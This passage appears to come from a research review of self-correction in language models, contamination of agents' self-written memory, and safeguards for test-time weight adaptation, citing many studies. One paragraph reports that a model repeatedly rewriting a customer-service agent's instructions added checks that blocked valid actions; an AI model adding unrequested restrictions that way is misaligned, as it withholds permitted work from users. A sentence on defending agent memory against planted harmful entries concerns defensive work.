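The models did have some sense of their own errors. On MalAlgoQA, they changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as correct ones. This sounds like good support for distrusting the first answer after a change, but correct answers are also more common to begin with. If the first pass is right with probability a, and the model is k times as likely to change a wrong answer, the share of changed answers that were wrong at first is

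(1 − a)k / [(1 − a)k + a]

With 80% accuracy and k = 3, 43% of changes abandon a wrong answer, so most abandon a correct one. With k = 21, 84% abandon a wrong answer. The break-even point at 80% accuracy is k = 4, and it rises with accuracy, reaching k = 9 at 90%.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence for rechecking in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. They tested five models without outside feedback on several kinds of task, including SAT and multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In SAT, a model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Finding them can be hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table shows the percentage of all questions on which revision corrected or spoiled an answer.

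| Model | SAT: corrected | SAT: spoiled | BBEH: corrected | BBEH: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 8.5 | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0 | 12.8 | 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

On SAT, revision corrected many wrong answers and made almost no correct answers wrong. On BBEH, it left two models with slightly fewer correct answers and the other three with more. Gains tended to be larger on BBEH subtasks whose answers were easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65. That figure is only indicative, because language models rated how easy each subtask was to check.

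Classifying a time series partly resembles both. The model can check whether traffic stayed high for several readings, much as it can check a logical formula, but it can't check in the same way whether that surge indicates a game. The second pass should therefore be better at catching a misread plot than a misleading note, although the DiatomSizeReduction failure shows that even a plot can be read in more than one way.

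### How the wording and the context affect a recheck

How an operator asks for a second answer can change the result considerably. Tao and colleagues first asked models to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. When they instead asked them to change an answer only if they found a specific error, the models revised far fewer film ratings and did less harm, though still some. MarsTSC's prompt, which presents the first answer as suspect, may also encourage unnecessary changes.

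Other tests found too little revision. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined the points in long chains of reasoning where a model looks back at an answer it has already reached. More than 90% of these reflections kept the answer, and usually fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models correct errors in their own output less readily than errors from outside. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced this difference by 89.3% on average, so the models could correct many of the errors but often didn't start to.

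The earlier reasoning can also anchor the review. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that reviewing work a second time in the session that produced it didn't help. After two reviews, 21.0% of the reported problems were real, compared with 26.2% after one. The paper proposes reviewing the work in a new session that doesn't include the conversation that produced it.

This suggests a third arrangement for a system like MarsTSC, in which a separate session classifies the series without access to the first answer or its reasoning, and the system drafts notes only when the two answers agree. This would prevent the second session from copying the first answer, although both sessions would still use the same model and reference notes and so could make the same mistake. The current second pass has access to the first pass's reasoning and can find a flaw in it, as happened in the DodgerLoopGame case.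 To keep that benefit, an operator can use the current second pass to choose the final answer and the separate session to decide whether to draft notes from it.

Outside information helps more reliably. Tao and colleagues told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct one. GPT-4o then scored 86.5%, compared with 79.1% when it revised without this information. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers alone, which the five models did at least 97% of the time. They corrected only 17% to 41% of their wrong answers, while guessing at random among the other three options would have corrected 33%. Even perfect error detection therefore doesn't guarantee a good correction, so a system that learns from corrected answers needs to check the corrections too.

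Li and colleagues support their second pass partly by citing *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark that reports substantial gains from self-correction with and without outside help. Its results are more favourable than Tao and colleagues', but they too show steadier gains when models could consult external resources.

### Errors that recur across runs and models

Separate runs can still share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed data from 53 people who asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models each of their questions 50 times. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of samples for 77% of the question sets. Of those answers, 48% were wrong. For 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong in every participant's data, even though the participants wrote their own prompts.

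Some of this consistency came from the layout of the questions. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same underlying answer on only 35% of 48 sampled questions, and GPT-4.1 on 56%. An operator can likewise make a recheck more demanding by reordering the classes or their notes in the prompt. An answer that changes with the order is a poor basis for an update, though a stable answer may also be wrong.

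Agreement among the samples rose with correctness in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Stopping once the samples had reached a consensus used 60% fewer of them without increasing the error rate. Ding concludes that agreement can help to decide how much computing to spend on a question, but can't by itself justify trusting the answer.

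Using a different model for the second pass reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them. On 15 questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong, they chose the same wrong option ten times, about twice as often as expected from their general preferences for certain options. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), whose largest comparison covers 349 models, found that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. A second model may therefore become less useful for catching the remaining mistakes as models improve.

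Models can be especially prone to making the same errors in specialised fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

### Delaying an update until independent evidence arrives

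A delay protects a system better if the evidence that arrives in the meantime comes from outside the model. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes StepLearn, which uses such evidence for agents that use websites or carry out simulated household tasks. After an informative step, StepLearn writes a rule that states when it applies, what to do, and what observable effect to expect. For example, if an agent picks a product that doesn't meet one of the user's conditions, the rule might be to check every condition before choosing a product.

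StepLearn keeps two copies of the rule. The agent can use one immediately, but only until the current task ends. The other is a hidden candidate. In later tasks, whenever the agent happens to take the kind of action the rule describes, StepLearn records the rule's prediction before the action and compares it with the result. A fixed program makes this comparison using page changes, error messages and rewards, so the model doesn't judge its own rule. The task that produced the rule can't count as evidence for it, and each later task counts at most once.

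If n tasks have given a clear verdict and n⁺ of them support the rule, StepLearn promotes it when

n⁺ ≥ m and n⁺ ≥ ρn

where m is the minimum number of supporting tasks and ρ the minimum success rate. MarsTSC's counter has no such minimum rate. It can reach 6 after 60 sightings and 54 misses, which is a rate of 53%, and a ρ of 0.8 would reject that note.

With GPT-5-mini as the agent, StepLearn completed 59.9% of website tasks and 84.0% of household tasks over five rounds, compared with 46.5% and 21.6% for an agent that learned nothing between tasks. It beat the best competing method by 4.3 and 12.7 points. As with MarsTSC, the reported ablations never remove the promotion gate, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from delaying the update.

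Checking rules after promotion improved StepLearn's results. When Zhao and colleagues stopped it from removing or downgrading unhelpful rules, its average success rate on household tasks over five rounds fell from 84.0% to 76.4%. Without this safeguard, the rate also dropped from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, which an operator who stopped the test after four rounds would have missed.

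*MAPLE-Guard* (2026) does test the removal of a promotion gate, though in a system with a different problem. The system protects a group of agents from harmful entries that an attacker has planted in their memory, and the gate decides which private entries the agents can share. Removing this gate weakened the defence more than removing any of the other three. But the gate had access to feedback about correct answers, which MarsTSC lacks during use, so the result supports waiting for good evidence more than it supports delay alone.

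StepLearn's evidence is also limited, because a predicted effect can follow an action for reasons unrelated to the rule. Zhao and colleagues leave testing whether a rule causes better results to future work. *Cortex* (2026) tests this more directly for the written rules of coding agents by running the same tasks with and without a candidate rule. It counts only tasks in which the rule was in the agent's context, so a rule that never appeared there can't pass. A rule also fails if it breaks a task the agent used to complete every time, unless the failure disappears when the test is repeated. Cortex applies the same comparison in reverse to decide whether to delete an existing rule.

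This kind of test would catch both false notes that MarsTSC's counters can miss. A note about morning traffic would make no difference to the results, and a note with the wrong interpretation of late spikes would make them worse. But the test requires tasks with known outcomes, and MarsTSC has already used its few labelled series in training.

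## Keeping a self-written memory from filling with errors

StepLearn and Cortex test a written rule before an agent relies on it. Many agents have no such test. They save a record of each task, look up similar records when a new task arrives, and save the new result in the same store.

Suppose a shopping agent buys a jacket without checking the size and saves the purchase as a success. When another customer wants a jacket, the agent finds that record, copies it without checking the size, and saves a second bad example. If the agent also writes rules for itself, it may infer from these records that sizes don't need checking. Deleting that rule later leaves both records in memory, so the agent can infer it again.

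### Agents imitate what they retrieve

In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured the copying step in three agents running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes programs to answer questions about hospital records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network. The more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the retrieved output. They call this experience-following. It helps when the retrieved output was right, but when that output was wrong, the agent repeats the error.

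Each agent started with 100 or 180 records. The table shows how often it succeeded under different rules for saving new ones.

| Results the agent saved | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| All | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Those a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Those that matched the true answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

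Saving everything gave worse results than saving nothing. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, so it shows the value of independent evidence, which an agent working alone wouldn't have.

The language model approved 1,781 of the 2,392 hospital results, but the agent got only about 750 right, so at least 58% of the approved results were wrong. Saving the approved results still nearly doubled accuracy compared with saving nothing, perhaps because a program with a wrong answer can still show which table to search. The driving agent did worse with this filter than with no new records. It retrieves only one record at a time, so no other record can offset a bad one, whereas the hospital agent retrieves four.

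Xiong and colleagues tested whether errors were building up by comparing the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same examples with the true paths filled in. The gap between the two widened over time when the agent saved every result or only those the language model approved. It closed when the agent saved only results that matched the true answer.

They also tested two deletion rules. The first removes records the agent has rarely retrieved. It shrank the stores by 60% to 85% and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points. The second removes a record if the agent has used it several times and those tasks went badly on average. This catches records that look relevant but whose answers don't carry over to the new task.

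The second rule's effect depends on who judges the results. When results were judged against true answers, the rule raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7%. When the language model was the judge, the rule lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%, well below the result with no new records. A weak judge does harm by admitting bad records and deleting good ones.

### Raw records or written rules

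Many agents also condense their records into rules, which are shorter and easier to reuse. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) uses the term "error reproduction" for a cycle in which a wrong rule shapes the agent's actions, the agent records those actions, and it then derives the same wrong rule from the records.

They compared four kinds of memory over ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The three benchmarks were ALFWorld, WebShop, and ScienceWorld, which simulates simple science experiments. The table shows success rates after the tenth round, with their own method in the last column.

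| Model and benchmark | No memory | Records | Rules | Both | Fresh guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama-4-Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
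| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

The paper's title overstates these results. Stored rules beat having no memory in all nine settings. But records alone beat rules alone in seven, and adding rules to the records made the agent worse in seven.

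### Writing guidance afresh for each task

Their method, Anti-Persistence, keeps the records and discards the rules. For each task, the agent does the following:

1. It looks up as many as ten similar past tasks, along with how it used its memory on each and how well that worked.
2. It chooses one of four options: use past records as they are, extract useful actions from successes, outline a plan from successes, or write warnings from failures.
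3. It retrieves about five records suited to that option and, unless it is using them as they are, writes guidance for this task only.
4. It attempts the task, saves the record and the outcome, and deletes the guidance.

The choice in step two goes to the option with the highest score:

score = (average past reward) + c √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar tasks found, and n is the number of those that used the option. The average gives more weight to similar and recent tasks. The second term, scaled by c, makes the agent more likely to choose options it has seldom tried. The reward is the task's outcome minus 0.05 for each extra call to the model, so the agent writes guidance only when it seems worth the extra calls. The agent averaged 9.3 model calls per task, compared with 9.5 for plain records.

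The clearest evidence for discarding the guidance is that success fell in a version that saved it for later tasks. With Llama-4-Scout, success fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on ALFWorld and from 46.3% to 34.0% on WebShop. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, it fell by 3.3 and 6.7 points.

Anti-Persistence didn't get the highest score in every test. With Gemma on ScienceWorld, storing both records and rules scored 56.3%, against 54.1% for Anti-Persistence. With Gemma on ALFWorld, Anti-Persistence scored 97.3% and Reflexion scored 98.0%. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent saves written reflections on its attempts. Both gaps are small for three runs.

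Its lead can also depend on the settings. Wang and colleagues tested five variants with Qwen3-Coder-Next on WebShop, three that discounted old results at different rates and two that retrieved one or ten records instead of five. All five scored between 44.7% and 48.7%, below the 50.7% for plain records. On ALFWorld, all five still beat plain records.

The evidence that errors reproduce is weaker than the evidence for the remedy. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. In most of the six settings they checked, new rules were more likely to be flagged if they came from records made under a flagged rule. The largest difference was 55 points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, by making every rule the agent retrieves for them look harmful. Wang and colleagues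 also don't report how many rules were in each group.

Comparing saving with discarding does not settle the matter either, because saved guidance could do all its damage through direct reuse, without the agent ever deriving a wrong rule again. Anti-Persistence prevents direct reuse, but bad guidance can still affect the records it leaves behind.

### Stores that end mostly clean or mostly false

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, studied the problem using a single fact, the revenue of an invented company. The store begins with ten records of this revenue, and in the main tests nine of them have one digit wrong. At each of 150 steps, a program picks eight records at random, the model answers a question about the revenue, and the program adds the answer to the store without deleting anything.

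What Chen and colleagues call the copy function describes the model's behaviour in this setting. It gives the probability of a false answer for each number of false records among the eight. The table shows the copy function for two models.

| False records out of 8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 3% | 5% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 10% | 93% | 100% |
| Ministral-8B | 3% | 4% | 10% | 21% | 33% | 71% | 86% | 100% |

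A short calculation shows when a rare error spreads. If a small share f of the store is false, the chance of retrieving one false record among k is about kf. Write γ₁ for the chance that the model then gives a false answer. The next record is false with probability kfγ₁, and the false share grows if that exceeds f:

γ₁ > 1/k

With eight records, the threshold is 12.5%. Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on the real capitals of 36 places, in stores that began 10% false. Comparing γ₁ with the threshold gave the right direction of change in 353 of 360 runs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because they measured γ₁ during the same runs. Also, only 19 stores ended mostly false, so always guessing that errors would become rarer would have been correct in as many as 341 runs.

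Once most of the retrieved records are false, the model copies them, so false records stay in the majority. Of 220 runs that started 90% false, 173 ended more than half false, 39 ended less than a third false, and eight ended in between. The average store was 79% false, but only 8% of runs ended within ten points of that figure, so an operator who saw only the average would expect a level of contamination that few runs had.

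Chance in the first few steps can decide how much of the store ends up false. In two runs, Gemma was first shown eight records, seven of them false. The store ended 7% false in the run where Gemma then answered correctly, and 99% false in the run where it gave the false answer.

Larger models had the same problem. Memory stores written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up mostly false in all 20 runs, and those written by GPT-4o did in 14 of 20. A model that knows nothing about an invented company has good reason to believe nine records over one, so these results don't necessarily show poor judgement.

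Starting with few errors didn't guarantee a clean store either. With Gemma, stores that started 10% false ended mostly false in 10 of 20 runs, although Gemma's γ₁ of 3% is far below the threshold. This is probably because γ₁ is an average over many facts. Stores that fill with a false value rarely yield a sample with only one false record, so the average comes mainly from facts the model handled well. In another test in the paper, all five models ended with contaminated stores on four facts and clean ones on the other five. Errors can therefore spread on particular facts even when the average copy rate is low.

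### Agreement, labels and early corrections

Chen and colleagues also tried several safeguards, including a consistency gate, which saves an answer only if it agrees with most of the retrieved records. For each of the five models, the gate helped or made no difference when the store started 10% false, but made matters worse or no better when it started 90% false. In a follow-up with three models, stores ended 73% to 93% false on average without the gate and 99% false with it. Without the gate, some stores recovered because the model occasionally gave the correct answer. The gate rejected those answers because they disagreed with the majority.

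Another safeguard labelled each record with its source, so that the model could discount its own earlier answers. When most of the records in a store were false at the start, the labels reduced contamination for only two of five models. They cut one model's copy rate from 80% to 22% but raised another's from 31% to 58%. The model's own answers were often as accurate as the records it had read, so a record's source was a poor guide to whether it was true.

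Chen and colleagues found that all five models ended with less contaminated memory stores when the labels were accurate than when they were random or misleading. Results with random labels were closer to those with misleading labels than to the midpoint between misleading and accurate labels. Contamination didn't fall steadily as the labels became more accurate, so a slightly informative label may not help.

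They also added records known to be true, which they call grounding, and found that this helps more when done early. Early records affect every later answer, and adding one true record to a store of n records multiplies the false share by n/(n + 1). Adding 15 to the original ten, nine of them false, lowers the false share from 90% to 36%. If the operator waits until the store has 145 records, 144 of them false, the same 15 leave it 90% false.

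In these tests, true records limited errors more when they came early. With 15 true records in 150 steps, 3 of 15 stores ended mostly false when the true records came first, 5 when they were evenly spread and 6 when they came last, compared with 7 when there were none. These numbers are small, but a larger test, with 220 runs per schedule, found the same order for 45, 75 and 120 true records. With 45, the final false share was 59% of its possible maximum when they came first, 67% when they were evenly spread and 77% when they came last.

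### How far these results carry over

Tests on invented facts overstate the danger for facts a model may already know. When every retrieved record was false, models copied the false value 100% of the time for invented facts, but 71% for the least familiar capitals and 41% for the most familiar. When two small models started with a store that was 90% false, it ended mostly false in 61 of 360 runs on capitals and 67 of 88 on invented figures. An agent's notes about a particular user or company are more like the invented facts, because the model has no other knowledge to check them against.

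The results also depend on how the agent retrieves records. Real systems usually rank them by similarity to the question instead of picking at random. With ranking, stores that started 10% false ended mostly false 3% of the time, compared with 53% under random picking. Stores that started 90% false always ended mostly false. A ranked search keeps returning nearly the same records, so a store that starts mostly true or mostly false tends to stay that way. Ranking can't favour the true record here, because the question doesn't contain the digit that differs.

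Chen and colleagues studied stores that never delete anything, so the results don't apply directly to systems that overwrite old notes. But an operator can still find the correct record in a store that keeps everything. In stores that were 90% false, four models answered correctly about 18% of the time on a single try, but at least one of eight tries was correct 69% of the time.

### Keeping notes that pass a test

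Other work supports checking notes before storing them. ConsistencyGate (Zhang and Li, 2026) admits a note only if repeated samples from the model agree, and Chen and colleagues credit it with reducing contamination. Chen and colleagues' own gate used a simpler rule, so its failure doesn't show that ConsistencyGate would fail. But both gates rely on agreement, which can't expose a mistake the model makes consistently.

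*From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Anchor, a system that tests how its notes affect its decisions. After a task, Anchor picks out the decisions that mattered, marks each as good or bad with hindsight, and writes a note about it. It then returns to that decision and calculates the probability of each possible action with and without the note. Anchor keeps the note only if the note changes those probabilities enough and in the right direction.

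It measures the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions with nothing in common. To pass, a note about a good decision must produce a change of at least 0.05 bits, and one about a bad decision at least 0.12. If there are two possible actions and a note raises the probability of the good one from 50% to 80%, the change is 0.07 bits, which is enough to pass. Most of the 2,785 candidate notes from ALFWorld had almost no effect, and some of the others made a bad action more likely.

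With Qwen3.5-27B, Anchor succeeded on 96.3% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 92.5% for the best of ten other methods. It stored 41% fewer notes than a version that kept every note. Its success rate was 28.6% higher, in relative terms, when it checked the direction of the change and not only the size.

One weakness of the test is that the model itself decides which past decisions were good, though it does so after seeing how the task turned out. On ALFWorld, Anchor compares only the first token of each action, so it may miss a note that changes which object the agent picks up. A note that helps at the decision it came from may also mislead the agent elsewhere, and the outside tests described earlier are better suited to catching this.

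### Losing good notes through rewriting

A memory can also get worse by losing correct information. One cause is context collapse, the loss of detail when a model repeatedly rewrites its notes in full. MarsTSC avoids this by editing notes one at a time.

Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* that repeated rewriting can also do harm by adding material. They had GPT-5.1 revise a customer-service agent's instructions and program after failures on complex tasks. The revisions added more and more checks, some of which blocked valid actions. When GPT-5.1 also had to preserve key points from the original, the agent succeeded on 52.8% of simple tasks, compared with 41.8% without that requirement, and it also did better on complex tasks.

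When a store is full and the agent moves to a new subject, its new notes can push out older ones that still work. Yu and colleagues protected entries with a reliable history and left the others open to change, which reduced the average loss on earlier tasks from 2.3% to 0.7%. But this kind of protection can preserve errors if the history is misleading. In Chen and colleagues' contaminated stores, the false records had the most agreement, so a rule that counted agreement as support would have protected them.

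### What would settle the disagreement

Across these findings, checks based on true answers or task results usually improved a memory, while checks based on what the memory already contained could make errors permanent when false entries were in the majority. The findings conflict on whether to store rules at all.

Wang and colleagues found that an agent's success on WebShop rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened new rules before the agent stored them. But adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered success from 56.0% to 44.0%. GPT-5.5 judged the rules by reading them, whereas Anchor measures their effect. Rules that pass Anchor's test might be worth adding to Anti-Persistence, but no one has tested this. Anchor and Anti-Persistence both scored about 96% on ALFWorld, but they used different models, so the scores don't show which is better.

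A fair test would give the same model the same tasks and compare plain records, fresh guidance, and stored rules that had passed each kind of check. Some runs should start with a memory that is mostly wrong. The test would also need many runs, because Chen and colleagues calculate that detecting a 30-point difference in how often two models' memories end up mostly false takes 44 runs per model, and most studies of agent memory use about three.

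Researchers need a separate experiment to test whether a deleted error can return through the records it influenced. They could plant a wrong rule, let agents work under it for several rounds, and then delete it. Half the agents would keep the records they made under the rule, and the other half would have theirs replaced with records from agents that never had it. If the rule came back more often in the first half, the records must have reintroduced it.

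### A procedure for writing, retrieving and deleting

No study has tested the following steps together, but each has some support in the experiments above.

1. Save what happened in each task, the result, and where the verdict on that result came from, such as a program's output or a user's correction. Mark a result as unverified if the only verdict is the model's own.
2. Log which notes the agent had in front of it during each task. Without this log, no one can trace the effects of a bad note.
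3. Check the first records by hand, before the agent begins to copy them. If the budget covers only 15 checks, spend most of them at the start. A new type of task probably needs its own early checks, since the agent has no good examples of it yet.
4. Retrieve a few similar records for each task and, if they need interpreting, write guidance from them and discard it afterwards. Start with about five records, then compare the results with those from plain records, because the best settings vary.
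5. Store a lasting rule only if it improves decisions or results on tasks with known outcomes. Agreement with existing notes isn't enough. Add or edit rules one at a time.
6. Delete records that the agent rarely retrieves, but keep the verified ones. Delete a record for poor results only if independent evidence shows that the results were poor.
7. When a rule turns out to be wrong, use the log to find the records and rules that came from it, and correct or remove those too.
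8. Look at important facts one by one. Ask the agent about each several times, with different records retrieved each time, and check the answers against a trusted source. An average over the whole store can hide a fact that the agent now gets wrong every time.

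## Limiting, detecting and reversing damage to weights

An operator can read and delete a false note, but a harmful change to a network's weights is spread over thousands or millions of numbers that mean nothing individually. The operator therefore has to limit such changes beforehand, look for damage in the model's behaviour, and undo it by restoring saved weights. Most research on this concerns image classifiers that keep adapting over a long stream of unlabelled images.

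### How much to let change

Niu and colleagues advise operators to update the smallest part of a model that can capture the expected shift. They also warn against lasting changes to many weights when the training signal is weak or there is no good way to recover.

Normalisation layers are the usual starting point. Recomputing their statistics works well when a shift affects all inputs in a similar way, as camera noise does, but a small batch gives unreliable averages. One remedy, which Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, blends the old and new means:

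μ = [N₀ / (N₀ + n)] μ_training + [n / (N₀ + n)] μ_batch

Here n is the number of new images and N₀ is a setting that the operator has to choose without labels. With N₀ = 64, a batch of 64 images gets half the weight and a single image gets 1.5%. The method doesn't work on vision transformers, a newer type of image network, because their normalisation layers compute statistics within each input instead of across a batch.

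Small added modules offer more flexibility. A low-rank adapter leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two narrow matrices, B and A, to it, so removing the adapter undoes all its updates. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, and B and A share an inner dimension of 8, the adapter has 12,288 numbers, about 2% as many as W.

Updating all the weights can correct the widest range of errors, but a wrong training signal can damage both the features a network extracts and the way it turns them into answers. Niu and colleagues recommend making lasting updates to all the weights only if the system can restore earlier weights.

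Updating only a small share of the weights makes damage easier to undo, but it doesn't prevent collapse. When Amar and Lindenbaum raised Tent's step size to 320 times the best setting, the model collapsed in all three runs and afterwards got 97% of uncorrupted images wrong. Even small updates can take much more memory than prediction alone, because computing them requires storing intermediate results. Niu and colleagues cite figures for one vision transformer showing that Tent needed 5,165 MB, compared with 832 MB for prediction alone.

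### Skipping uncertain and redundant inputs

EATA, the more selective variant of Tent, trains on an input x only if it passes two tests:

H(x) < E₀ and |cos(p(x), m)| < ε

H(x) is the entropy of the prediction, p(x) is the list of predicted probabilities, and m is a running average of earlier predictions. The entropy test removes inputs with uncertain predictions, and the cosine test removes inputs whose predictions resemble those the model has already learned from.

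For 1,000 classes, Amar and Lindenbaum set E₀ to ½ ln 1000 − 1, or 2.45, and ε to 0.05. A prediction split evenly among 11 classes has an entropy of 2.40, so it passes the first test despite being very uncertain. A confident mistake also passes, because its entropy is much lower.

The full version of EATA also adds a penalty for changing weights that were important to the original model:

penalty = β Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i⁰)²

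θ_i⁰ is a weight's original value, β sets the strength of the penalty, and F_i estimates the weight's importance from a small sample of the original kind of data.

SAR combines the entropy filter with a search for weights that tolerate small disturbances:

min over θ of the max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ r of H(x; θ + Δ)

SAR moves the weights a distance r in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the weights as they were before the move. This favours weights where entropy stays low nearby, so a noisy update does less harm. SAR also restores the original weights when average entropy becomes very low, because a collapsed model is nearly certain of every answer.

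Both methods can still learn from confident mistakes, and bad inputs can make such mistakes more common. In *Beyond Clean Data*, Wang, Wang and Gao (2026) mixed contaminated recordings into streams of sensor data. In the two examples they plotted, the model got a larger share of its pseudo-labels wrong than it did on clean streams.

Skipping inputs also discards information that could still be useful. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to recover some of it with *HSTTA*, a system that matches brain recordings to the pictures people were looking at. HSTTA arranges the pictures in a tree of groups. If the model is unsure which picture matches a recording, HSTTA moves up the tree until a group's total probability reaches a threshold, then trains the model to match the recording to that group.

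HSTTA sets the threshold without labels by comparing recordings of the same picture from different sessions. It takes the lowest threshold at which the group chosen from one session contains the top picture from another often enough. On the main benchmark, HSTTA was 17.9 percentage points more accurate than the best earlier adaptation method for such recordings. But HSTTA revisits a fixed set of recordings, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on long streams.

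### Pulling the weights back

CoTTA takes its pseudo-labels from a teacher, the slowly averaged copy described earlier. If φ are the teacher's weights and θ those of the model in training, each update sets

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)θ

with α close to 1. CoTTA then returns a random selection of the trained model's weights to their original values:

θ ← m ⊙ θ₀ + (1 − m) ⊙ θ

Each entry of m is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A change to a weight survives n further updates with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, half of the changes from a bad update are gone after 69 further updates and 99% after 458. Useful changes disappear at the same rate. The effects of an old mistake can also remain after the weights it changed are reset, because the pseudo-labels it distorted have shaped later updates.

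RDumb is simpler. It restores all the original weights after every 1,000 updates, whatever the model's condition.

### How the safeguards have performed

The standard early test was a single pass through the 15 kinds of corruption in CIFAR-10-C without resets. Maharana and colleagues collected these error rates:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| No updates | 43.5% |
| Recomputed normalisation statistics only | 20.4% |
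| Tent | 20.7% |
| SAR | 20.3% |
| EATA | 17.8% |

SAR's error was within half a point of the statistics-only result on every corruption, so its weight updates apparently had little effect here. Tent did better than statistics alone on the first three corruptions and worse on ten of the remaining twelve. Damage may have accumulated, or Tent may help more with harder images, since the five corruptions on which it helped were also the five on which statistics alone had the highest error. The test used only one fixed order, so it can't separate these explanations.

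Maharana and colleagues warn that methods may benefit from this predictable order, and that the benchmark has a fixed list of corruptions and no unknown classes. *RDumb* used a much longer stream in which the corruptions changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse on this stream than a model that never adapted.

Results on text are worse. In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested models that answer questions by extracting words from a passage. Each model went through streams of seven or eleven tasks, with no signal when the task changed. The tasks included trivia, misspelled questions, machine-transcribed questions, and questions in Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. The table shows how often the extracted answer exactly matched the reference, averaged over six streams, for a standard model and one trained to be more robust.

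| Method | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 54.2% | 58.5% |
| Tent | 26.8% | 43.0% |
| CoTTA | 39.1% | 53.9% |
| SAR | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| CTTA-T | 55.9% | 59.4% |

On average, all three older methods did worse than leaving the model alone, but the results depended heavily on the order of the tasks. With the standard model, CoTTA beat the no-update baseline by 1.3 points on one seven-task stream but fell 40 points short of it on one of the eleven-task streams, so an operator who had tried only the favourable order would have thought CoTTA safe.

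Liu and colleagues' CTTA-T also uses a teacher and lets it change faster when the subject matter shifts. It randomly restores the teacher's weights, whereas CoTTA restores those of the model being trained. Without restoration, CTTA-T scored 47.6% with the standard model, well below the no-update baseline. Restoration added an average of 5.5 points on the shorter streams and 11.0 on the longer ones, as expected if it removes damage that builds up.

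Liu and colleagues also compared filters for the pseudo-labels. Keeping only confident predictions worked worse than keeping them all. Their own filter, which did better, runs the teacher several times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and rejects predictions that vary too much between runs.

### Balancing the predicted classes

EATA's filters don't stop a model from favouring a few classes. In *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, Chung, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that EATA reached 49.8% accuracy on ImageNet-C while predicting some classes far too often and others hardly at all.

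Amar and Lindenbaum's method, SCALAR, corrects this imbalance before the model trains on its pseudo-labels. It keeps the probabilities from recent predictions, usually the latest 1,024, in a table with one row per image and one column per class. Then it repeats two operations five times:

1. Rescale each row so that an image's probabilities add up to 1.
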